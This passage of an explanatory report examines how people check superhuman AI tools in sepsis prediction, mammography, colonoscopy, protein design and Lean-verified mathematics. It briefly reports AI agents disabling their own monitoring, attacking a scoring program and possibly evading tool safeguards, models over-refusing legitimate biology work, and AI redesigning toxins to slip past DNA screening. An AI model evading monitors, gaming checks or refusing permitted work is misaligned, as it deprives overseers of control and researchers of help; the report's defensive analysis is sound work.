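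Researchers usually judge such a model by its *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model, but an outside test published in 2021 found 0.63. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites this result as an example of a failure that hospitals hadn't noticed in routine use.

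Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons for the gap. The model treated antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, but a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so she may learn nothing from a correct alarm at that point. Epic had also tested the model against labels that didn't come from clinical criteria. The model didn't transfer well between hospitals either. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, its AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83.

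Epic released a second version in 2022, which adjusts to each hospital's own records. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC reported by Epic | 0.76–0.83 | 0.83–0.86 |
| AUC in the four health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

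The new version did about as well as Epic had said it would, and it beat the old one at every site. Even so, at least three out of four patients it flagged didn't develop sepsis. (The last row assumes that each hospital sets the alarm to catch 60% of cases.)

Most alarms are false because sepsis is rare. At the University of Michigan, 4.1% of the patients in the analysis developed it. The alarm caught 60% of them, but it also went off for 17% of everyone else. Among 1,000 patients, 41 develop sepsis, and the alarm flags 25 of them. It also flags 163 of the 959 who don't. Only 25 of the 188 flagged patients, or 13%, have the condition. In general, the share of flagged patients who really have a condition is

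*s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)),

where *p* is how common the condition is, *s* is the share of cases the alarm catches, and *f* is how often it goes off for patients without the condition. If 41% of the patients had sepsis instead of 4.1%, the same alarm would be right 71% of the time.

A doctor can check each alarm by examining the patient and ordering tests, so in principle humans can check this tool well, but the number of alarms makes this difficult. The model recalculates its scores every 15 minutes, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alarms to catch one case that begins within the next 12 hours. After answering many false alarms, they have good reason to expect the next one to be false too. Hospitals can silence repeated alarms, but this doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

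When the new version was right, it typically warned of sepsis 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors did anything to suggest they suspected it. That could be long enough to save a life, but Wong and colleagues didn't measure the effect on deaths.

They also point out that the alarm may have influenced its own score. Their definition of sepsis required a doctor to have ordered antibiotics and a test for infection, so a false alarm that prompted a doctor to order both could help itself be counted as correct. Recorded sepsis rates didn't change after the hospitals switched versions, which suggests the effect was small.

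Many health care organizations have not installed the improved version. In August 2025, Epic said that 95 were using version 2 and more than 100 were still using version 1.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence that a medical AI tool can be deployed safely comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (a breast X-ray). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard reading or reading with AI.

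In the AI group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The researchers then waited two years to count *interval cancers*, which are found after a woman has been told her mammogram looks normal. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The first row below comes from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which Sánchez summarizes.

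| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. They found 29% more cancers with about half the work and no more false alarms.

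Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI reading was no more than 20% worse on interval cancers, and they did, but they didn't show that it was better. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", with 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher than without it.

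The table also shows that radiologists working with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer turned up in the following two years, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced in that time. Some were presumably dangerous cancers caught early, which is the purpose of screening. Others may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. Sánchez notes that the trial didn't measure this, or whether fewer women died of breast cancer.

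MASAI is still much better evidence than a high score on a set of stored images. It tested the program and the radiologists together on ordinary patients, then followed those patients to find missed cancers. It also used the radiologists sensibly, because the program never cleared a woman by itself and it assigned a second reader to the mammograms that most needed another look.

But the results apply to this arrangement and this version of the program, and companies keep updating their software. *Performance across different versions* used mammograms from Norway to compare a newer version with the one used in the trial. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave that score to only about 45% of the cancers that screening had missed. In Sweden's arrangement, a single radiologist would have read the mammograms for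 the other 55%.

### Whether people improve on a better tool

AI and radiologists did well together in the Swedish trial, but this isn't typical. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analyzed 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

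It mattered a great deal which one that was. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on their results by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding people made its results worse by 0.54. Two tasks from a single set of experiments by Cabrera and others show the pattern:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photos | 81% | 73% | 90% |
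| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. Participants could recognize many of the AI's mistakes about birds, but they were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so they had little basis for disagreeing with the AI there.

Developers often try to help by showing how confident the AI is or explaining its answer, but on average neither made a significant difference. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examines the same studies and offers a reason. Most gave participants no feedback on whether their decisions were right, so participants couldn't learn when the AI was reliable. Explanations were associated with better results in studies that gave feedback and worse results in studies that didn't.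 This is only a correlation, but it is discouraging for medicine, where feedback can be slow. A radiologist may not learn about a missed cancer for two years.

Experiments with doctors and language models have had mixed results. In a 2024 trial led by Goh, 50 doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions, and half of them could consult GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* calls these results "sobering".

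Doctors may do better at other tasks. In a second trial of 92 doctors, GPT-4 raised scores on decisions about managing patients' care by 6.5 percentage points, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. Doctors using it also spent about two minutes longer on each case. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that the format of a model's advice had a large overall effect on how accurately doctors diagnosed radiology cases, but it detected no improvement when they saw the model's standard answer or a list of possible diagnoses.

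The people who knew least gained the most. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* tested 68 medical students on diagnosing diseases of the joints and immune system. Students with a language model got 77.5% right, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85% of the students with a model named the right disease and none of the others did.

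That is a remarkable improvement, but these students were not usefully checking the model. If none of them could have made the diagnosis alone, few could have noticed a wrong one. Something similar may have happened in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, in which 28 doctors diagnosed rare blood diseases. Specialists did better than junior doctors at first, but the difference disappeared once both groups saw the model's suggestions.

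Wrong advice can also mislead experts. Sánchez describes experiments in which doctors read mammograms much less accurately when the AI was wrong, and a trial in which doctors made errors because of a model's bad advice even though they had been trained in how AI works.

### The bind

A doctor who checks an AI that diagnoses better than she does can catch many of its mistakes and still make the results less accurate overall. Suppose the AI gets 90 out of 100 cases right, and the doctor overrules it in 20. She corrects five of its ten mistakes but replaces 15 right answers with wrong ones, so together they get 90 + 5 − 15 = 80 cases right. If she had accepted every answer, they would have got 90 right, but she would not have been checking the AI, and all ten mistakes would have reached patients.

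To raise accuracy, the doctor has to correct more wrong answers than she spoils right ones. This gets harder as the AI improves, because it makes fewer mistakes for her to find. If the AI is right 99 times out of 100, spoiling even one answer lowers accuracy unless she also corrects the single error. The models of late 2026 are far stronger than GPT-4, so doctors who use them probably find it harder to improve on the AI's answers than the doctors in these trials did.

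However, a doctor who wrongly changes a few routine diagnoses may still be well worth having if she stops a fatal overdose. Average scores don't capture that benefit, but it is a good reason to keep a human check on decisions that could kill someone. The check works only if the doctor can recognize the dangerous mistakes, though, and a wrong dose that looks sensible is harder to spot than an absurd one.

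The doctor is also more likely to catch the AI's mistakes when she has information it lacks. The shopkeeper in Karnofsky's scheme could overrule the program because it had no data on the roadworks outside. Likewise, a patient may tell a doctor about a symptom that isn't in the records. Writing down her own diagnosis before she sees the AI's, as Sánchez suggests, would help by giving her an independent opinion to compare with it.

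Another solution is to divide the work instead of having a person review all of it. In MASAI, the program determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that gave people and AI separate parts of a task. These experiments had better results than average, but were too few to be conclusive.

Hospitals can sometimes use an AI without having a doctor check it. Sánchez describes one that looks for eye damage in people with diabetes and decides without a specialist's review. In a trial with 900 people, it caught 87% of cases and correctly cleared 91% of those without the disease. Because nobody checks its individual answers, its safety depends on the trial and on what happens to the patients it refers. In other fields, a computer can check some kinds of answer, such as a formal mathematical proof, but no program can check a diagnosis that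 way.

### Whether doctors lose their skill

Even a doctor who starts out as a good check on AI may not remain one. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for and removes *adenomas*, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Since the early 2020s, some hospitals have used AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced it in late 2021. The centers used the AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could see how the same 19 doctors did without it.

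In the three months before they started using the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in only 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and become less attentive without it.

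With the AI on, the rate was 25.3%, so a trial comparing AI days with non-AI days would have reported an improvement from 22.4%, although the doctors had done at least as well before they had the AI. Budzyń and colleagues think some earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of AI for this reason. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to know without checking whether the doctors in those trials had been using AI.

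The study has serious limits. It compared different patients at different times, and although the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the groups may have differed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study nearly doubled. Detection rates may have dropped because the doctors were busier. Nobody recorded how long they spent looking, which Zhou considers an important gap. The two centers with the highest rates at the start also had the largest drops, as one would expect if their early results had been partly luck.

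Two other studies have not found the same decline. For *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 Norwegian doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study counted colonoscopies in which they found a growth of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
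| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors hardly changed. The less experienced ones did better with the AI, but after adjusting for differences between patients, their skill was about the same afterward as before.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the AI was gone, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Doctors might pay less attention while they have an AI to rely on and recover once they lose it. But this wouldn't explain the results of *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), in which a Japanese hospital put AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms for three years and detection in the other rooms didn't decline. That study wasn't randomized, and doctors may have improved over the three years for other reasons, which could hide a decline.

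The Polish result is therefore a reason to watch for a loss of skill, but it doesn't establish that AI usually causes one. In a survey of 124 doctors who used colonoscopy AI in the US veterans' health system, a quarter worried about relying on it too much, according to AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*.

Hospitals can check whether their doctors are losing skill by regularly measuring their performance without AI. The Polish centers could see a drop only because they turned the AI off on some days. A hospital that leaves it on every day won't know how well its doctors would manage if the AI failed, or whether they could still tell when it was wrong.

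## Protein design tools and their misuse

With AI that works on proteins, malicious use of correct answers is a greater worry than errors, which cause most of the harm from medical AI. These protein tools include AlphaFold, the standard example of a safe superhuman tool, and newer programs that design proteins unlike any in nature.

### What AlphaFold does

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does, such as carrying oxygen or digesting starch. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids quickly and cheaply, but measuring the shape in a laboratory can take months or years.

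AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from the order of its amino acids. It compares the protein with related ones in other species and picks out amino acids that tend to change together. If the 30th amino acid usually differs whenever the 85th does, the two probably touch in the folded protein, even though they are far apart along the chain. A neural network trained on laboratory measurements uses these clues to predict the protein's shape.

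AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well its prediction would do on a standard accuracy test if the protein's structure were measured. In that test, researchers take the distances between an amino acid and its neighbors, calculate the share that the prediction gets right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter), and average the four shares. For example, if 10, 14, 18 and 20 out of 20 distances pass, the shares are 50%, 70%, 90% and 100%, and the score is 77.5.

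Users generally trust the parts of a predicted structure that score above 90 and ignore those that score below 50, which are often stretches of the chain with no fixed shape. The score covers only the local fit, so two halves of a protein can both score well even if AlphaFold has placed them at the wrong angle to each other. The program estimates that error separately.

AlphaFold's reputation for safety is deserved. It only predicts protein structures, and it takes no actions and makes no plans. Its confidence scores indicate which predictions are most likely to be wrong, and a laboratory can check the others. A mistake usually leads to some wasted experiments. Misuse is also hard to imagine, since knowing a toxin's structure doesn't give someone the toxin.

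### From shapes to sequences

Design tools reverse the task. The user describes a shape or a job, such as attaching to a certain virus, and the program proposes a sequence of amino acids. A chain of only 100 amino acids has 20^100 possible sequences, or about 10^130, which is too many to test one by one.

Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024) explain in *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI)* how some common protein design tools work together. They wrote as individuals associated with Rosetta Commons, a consortium of scientists who develop protein software. RFdiffusion generates a three-dimensional backbone from the user's requirements, and ProteinMPNN proposes sequences that could fold into that backbone. Designers often then use a predictor such as AlphaFold, which doesn't design proteins itself, to check whether a sequence's predicted shape matches the one they wanted.

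These methods have already produced useful medicine. South Korea and the United Kingdom approved a COVID-19 vaccine made with computationally designed proteins, and according to Curtis and colleagues it outperformed AstraZeneca's in clinical tests. In Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, mentions new antidotes to snake venom.

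Most of the abilities that make protein design tools dangerous also make them useful. A model that predicts how well a virus attaches to human cells could help someone find a more dangerous variant or a treatment for the virus. Curtis and colleagues add that it is often unclear which use is more likely. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals showed that a drug discovery model could propose thousands of toxic molecules within hours.

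### The Paraphrase Project

A protein design is only a file until someone makes the protein. Scientists usually order DNA that encodes it from a specialist company, which then has a chance to stop a dangerous order. As *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains, these companies compare each order with databases of known toxins and pathogens. They also check who the customer is and whether the stated purpose is plausible.

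In late 2023, Horvitz and his colleague Bruce Wittmann began investigating whether AI could get around the comparison. A design tool might change a toxin's sequence enough that the software no longer recognized it, while keeping the shape that makes it toxic. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to paraphrasing a sentence, which changes the words but keeps the meaning.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested biosecurity screening using design software that anyone can download. They generated about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins on a computer, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. Screening software flagged nearly all the originals but missed many of the variants, and one program missed more than 75% of the potential toxins.

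The team worked with screening companies for ten months on a patch before publishing. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the patched programs caught an average of 97% of the variants that were more likely to keep working, according to computer predictions. Leaving out the others is reasonable because a toxin that no longer works is no threat, but the 97% figure is only as reliable as those predictions.

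Nobody made these proteins, so we don't know how many would have been toxic. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, tested harmless proteins in the laboratory instead. Some redesigned proteins had almost the same predicted shape as the original but didn't do its job. The team concluded that the design tools of the time could not reliably redesign a protein to escape screening and still work. Testing the designs also took a lot of time, skill and money, which an attacker would need too.

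Other experts agreed that design is the easier part. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University took the risk seriously but said that producing enough of a working toxin is far from simple. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA supplier, told reporters that the number of people who have tried to produce malicious proteins is "close to zero". This is reassuring about past misuse, but suppliers can count only the attempts they notice.

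As the Go researchers found with KataGo, a patch that stops an old attack may fail against a new one. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) therefore tried a different attack, in which a customer orders a redesigned gene in short pieces. Two of the four patched programs performed well without further changes, even with pieces a quarter of the length that US guidance then required suppliers to check. The other two improved after upgrades. One had been missing dangerous pieces, and the other had raised too many false alarms, which can wear down the people who review orders, as they do hospital staff.

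This is a better result than any of the Go defenses achieved, but Wittmann and colleagues don't expect it to last. The software checks for resemblance to known threats, so it will fail once AI can design harmful proteins that don't resemble any of them. Current design tools seem largely unable to do this. Screening proteins by function would solve the problem, but as of July 2026 no such system was ready for use.

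### Safeguards on the tools themselves

Developers can also try to prevent misuse before anyone orders DNA. *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, suggests leaving data about viruses and toxins out of a tool's training. A tool trained without this data might be unable to design viral proteins or toxins. But vaccine designers need tools trained on data about viruses, and someone who can download a tool may be able to train it further and restore part of what its developers left out.

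Another option is *managed access*, which means giving a powerful tool only to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes four levels of risk. Its rules are stricter for people who want to download a model than for people who use it over the internet, where the developer can watch for suspicious requests.

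| Risk level | Example | Who can download it | Who can use it online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | anyone | anyone |
| 2, low | a broad model of proteins or genomes from many species, with no laboratory validation | identified, legitimate users | anyone |
| 3, medium | designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | the same, with a reason to use it | identified, legitimate users |
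| 4, high | learned from the genomes of dangerous pathogens, with new experiments to validate it | the same, with a specific project that needs it | the same, with a reason to use it |

The broad model in this table is at level 2, below two much narrower models. Carter and Butchello count breadth as a risk factor, but a tool's subject matter and the data behind it can matter more. This is another reason not to sort AI systems only by properties such as generality, as Aguirre's scheme does.

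Someone still has to decide which applicants are legitimate. At level 2, an institutional email address and a quick check of the institution may be enough. At level 4, the developer might ask for funding documents or contact a colleague of the applicant. Such checks tend to favor people at rich, established universities over those at newer or poorer institutions, particularly in the Global South. They also cost money, which a small academic group may not have once the original project ends.

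*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes giving much of the work of preventing misuse to research institutions, which already vet their staff. The idea comes from banking, where banks have to identify customers and report suspicious payments. A university would vouch for a researcher, and the company hosting the tool would compare the researcher's designs with the stated project. Designs that resemble influenza proteins make sense for someone developing a flu vaccine, but someone who claimed to be studying mitochondria would have to explain them.

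Their reason for checking people is that nobody can reliably tell from a new protein's sequence whether it is dangerous. But a real scientist can have bad intentions. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from a researcher at a US Army laboratory, who would probably have passed every check in the table. Monitoring what people do with a tool could help, provided they use it online.

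A newer method checks what the user enters. Yassif, Teran and Palmer's *AI Can Design New Proteins. It's Time to Build Real Biosecurity Guardrails* describes NTI's early version of this check for tools that design *binders*, proteins that attach to a chosen target. A binder may be completely new, but its target is usually a known protein, so experts can list the targets that would be dangerous to interfere with. The program also recognizes targets similar in function to those on the list.

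Checking a protein's intended target against a list is much easier than judging a protein that has never existed. The method works only for binders so far, and the list needs more work. A medicine may need to attach to the same target as a toxin, so a match can justify a closer look at the user but doesn't prove bad intent. Yassif and colleagues suggest combining the method with access programs for trusted users.

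### Whether restrictions come too late

Many scientists object that the most popular design tools are already free to download, so restrictions would mainly slow honest research. Curtis and colleagues surveyed people in the field and found that about half had seen at least one published article whose safety implications concerned them. Yet most did not believe the safety reasons developers gave for withholding tools.

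One recent cause of their distrust was a 2024 paper on AlphaFold 3, which *Nature* published without the files needed to run the program. After an open letter complained that other scientists couldn't reproduce the work, a Google DeepMind employee announced that the company would release the model within six months. Many scientists doubted that safety had been the reason for withholding it. Today anyone can use a version online, and academic and other noncommercial users can download the model.

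The objection is largely right for existing tools. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that a developer who releases a complete model can't take it back, and that users can remove any safeguards built into it. Asking for identification on the official website achieves little if copies are available elsewhere.

The argument against restricting access is less convincing for unreleased tools. Data, especially about pathogens, is a major bottleneck in this field, so a developer who has run new experiments on dangerous viruses may have a tool that others can't easily copy. Carter and Butchello expect few tools to reach the upper two levels. Managed access can even help some honest users, because a tool that runs on the developer's computers is available to laboratories that couldn't afford the computers to run it themselves.

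Restricting a few such tools would therefore do fairly little harm to medicine. Broad restrictions would do far more, and Curtis and colleagues particularly oppose limits based on the computing power used to train a model, because a small model with the right data can be more dangerous than a large one.

### When an agent operates the tools

The difficulty of using protein design tools has been an unplanned safeguard against misuse. Someone who wants to design a protein has to choose among dozens of programs, install them, prepare the inputs and decide which results to believe. A general-purpose AI agent can now do much of this.

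*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes a test at Anthropic of whether Claude could design protein binders on its own. Two models, one of them the restricted Mythos Preview, received the names of 16 target proteins, a computing budget and about 16,000 words of general guidance. Over one or two days, with no help on design decisions, they researched the targets, installed free design programs and chose 30 designs per target in each run.

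Two outside laboratories then made the proteins. One target gave no usable measurements. Across the other 15, 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) attached to their target, and 14 targets had at least one successful design. On one target, 28 of the models' 90 designs worked, compared with 9 of 245 in an earlier open competition. Better design programs may explain part of that gap, but the result would have been good for a team of specialists.

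The experiment shows that an agent can supply most of the expertise that these tools used to require. Every design program the agent used was free and about as narrow as AlphaFold. But attaching to a protein is only a first step toward a medicine, and designing a binder is a different task from disguising a toxin.

The distinction between a tool and an agent also no longer holds when an agent uses the tool. If an AI agent, instead of a person, reads AlphaFold's prediction and chooses the next step, AlphaFold becomes a component of that agent. Its code does not change, so a regulator who examined only AlphaFold would not detect the difference.

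The Frontier Model Forum, an association of the leading AI companies, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that agents may let people with little training use advanced biological tools, and may let experts create worse threats than they could otherwise. Two systems that each look acceptable on their own may be dangerous together, so the forum wants developers to test them in combination.

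SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures biological risks from AI, has started testing AI agents on protein design. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, report that agents in its ABC-Bench tests were increasingly able to do security-relevant tasks in both protein design and laboratory work. In another benchmark, ABLE, agents used protein design tools effectively but were inconsistent on jobs with many steps.

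That weakness may already be out of date. Mueller and Donoughe reviewed work from 2025, and Anthropic's models completed long design projects the following summer. But about two-thirds of the guidance those models received covered how to organize the work, such as managing the budget and checking results. Anthropic had refined this part over several trial runs, so an agent given only a short request might still do much worse.

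Laboratory work is another obstacle. In the trial of mid-2025 models, AI made no significant difference to whether beginners completed a core set of laboratory tasks. However, automated laboratories that accept orders over the internet could make hands-on skills less important.

Safeguards inside each design tool won't be enough, because agents may ignore them, get around them or switch them off, as the Frontier Model Forum notes. This is easy to believe, since OpenAI agents disabled their own monitoring in October 2026. An agent that can't use a locked tool may also find an open one that does the same job, or build a rough copy from published papers.

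The companies that run the agents are in a better position to act because they can see a whole project, including which programs the agent runs and what it does with the results, whereas a design tool receives only one request at a time. They can also require human approval for risky steps. According to Yassif and colleagues, these companies have begun to guard against biological misuse, while free design tools have almost no protection. OpenAI and Anthropic have trusted-access programs for their biology products, GPT-Rosalind and Claude Science.

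These safeguards inconvenience honest users too. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a bioengineer describes his daily experience with the leading models in May 2026 as "one of frustration", because they refuse so much legitimate work. The safeguards also don't cover general-purpose models that people can download and modify, which are only some months behind the best.

Someone still has to make a protein after it is designed, so screening DNA orders remains valuable even if every earlier safeguard fails. But AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) points out that such screening is voluntary and that some laboratories can buy machines to synthesize DNA themselves. In June 2026, an open letter called for laws requiring DNA suppliers to screen every order and keep records.

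## Machine-written proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can check the work of an AI that outperforms them far more easily than doctors can. A proof can be extremely hard to find but easy for a computer to check, so people can use a system far better at mathematics than they are and still know whether its answers are right.

In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow uses Facebook to illustrate how much harder it can be to find an answer than to check one. Suppose someone has to find 300 users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed group in an instant by looking up 44,850 pairs. But three billion users form more than 10^2,000 groups of that size, and nobody knows a method much faster than trying them all. The *P versus NP* question is whether every problem whose answers are easy to check also has a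 fast way to find them. It is still open, though Fortnow is confident that the answer is no.

### How Lean checks a proof

A *proof assistant* is a program that mechanically checks each step of a formal proof. The one behind most recent AI mathematics is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013. This is a Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
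  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

The first line is the claim that for any whole numbers a and b, if both are even, then so is a + b. Lean's library defines an even number as one that equals some number added to itself, so the next two lines write a as m + m and b as n + n. The last line gives m + n as the number that equals a + b when added to itself, and uses a built-in procedure called `omega` for the arithmetic.

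Lean expands these lines into a much more detailed proof and passes it to the *kernel*, a small program that applies a fixed set of logical rules and accepts the proof only if every step follows. This limits the harm from mistakes elsewhere in Lean. If a bug made `omega` produce an invalid proof, the kernel would reject it. Programmers have also written independent versions of the kernel, so anyone who distrusts one can use another.

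The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it. But users have to keep the AI away from the checking. Lean allows an author to write `sorry` in place of a missing step, or to add an assumption as an axiom, and a careless reader could overlook either. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to fool a scoring program, so it would be unwise to let a similar agent report on its own proofs. It is safer for a person to decide in advance exactly what statement is to be proved, run the kernel on a separate computer and have Lean list the axioms that the proof uses.

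### From AlphaProof to general-purpose models

A fast and reliable check is also useful for training. Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof in July 2024. Its only job is to take a formal statement and return a Lean proof. A language model first translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical writing into Lean. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each statement, combining a neural network with a search as KataGo does, and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted. Bad translations did little damage, because AlphaProof could still learn from working on a statement that nobody intended.

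For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variations and trained on them before returning to the original. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, bringing the combined score to silver-medal level. But people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days.

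General-purpose models overtook it within a year. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of that year's six problems within the contestants' time limit. They wrote their proofs in ordinary English, so human experts had to grade them.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 results on much harder problems that had been open. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that they came from the company's latest internal model, not from a system built for mathematics. OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, and those it solved took an average of about three hours of computing each.

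Models can also translate existing proofs into Lean. In September 2026, Claude did this for Fermat's Last Theorem in under two weeks, according to 72news.ru (2026), a Russian news site. Mathematicians had begun a similar project in 2024 with five years of funding.

Only some of OpenAI's 372 results came with Lean versions. The lack of one matters less than it might seem for famous theorems and more for other results. For example, a partial result on the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, had no Lean version and had to be retracted because of a sign error.

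Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step. Experts check claims about famous problems closely enough to catch such errors themselves, but a mistake in a minor result could go unnoticed for years.

### The proof that VP ≠ VNP

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, and OpenAI then released its own. Aaronson noted that month, in a post titled *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, that both companies had published Lean versions.

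The problem concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. Larger tables work similarly, with one product for every way of picking entries so that each row and each column has exactly one. If the rows are workers, the columns are jobs, and each entry is 1 if the worker can do the job and 0 if not, the permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different job they can do.

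A 20-by-20 table has about 2.4 × 10^18 such products. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes only a few thousand operations. Nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and the computer scientist Leslie Valiant suspected none existed.

*VP* is, roughly, the class of formulas that a computer can evaluate with only additions and multiplications, in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. The determinant is in VP. *VNP* appears to be a larger class, and it includes the permanent. Valiant showed that the permanent is among the hardest formulas in VNP, so the two classes differ if and only if the permanent is not in VP.

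Fortnow explains that Anthropic's proof gives a minimum number of steps for the permanent of an n-by-n table. For some constant c and large enough n, it is at least

2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c(log n)^(1/3)).

The exponent on the right eventually exceeds any fixed exponent as n increases, but it grows very slowly. Ignoring c and using base-2 logarithms, it reaches 4 when n is 2^64 and 10 when n is 2^1000. The best known methods take roughly 2^n steps, so the true difficulty could be far above Anthropic's minimum.

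The Lean versions show that the theorem follows from Lean's axioms and the formal definitions of VP and VNP. To rely on the theorem, a skeptical mathematician needs to read those definitions but not the proof.

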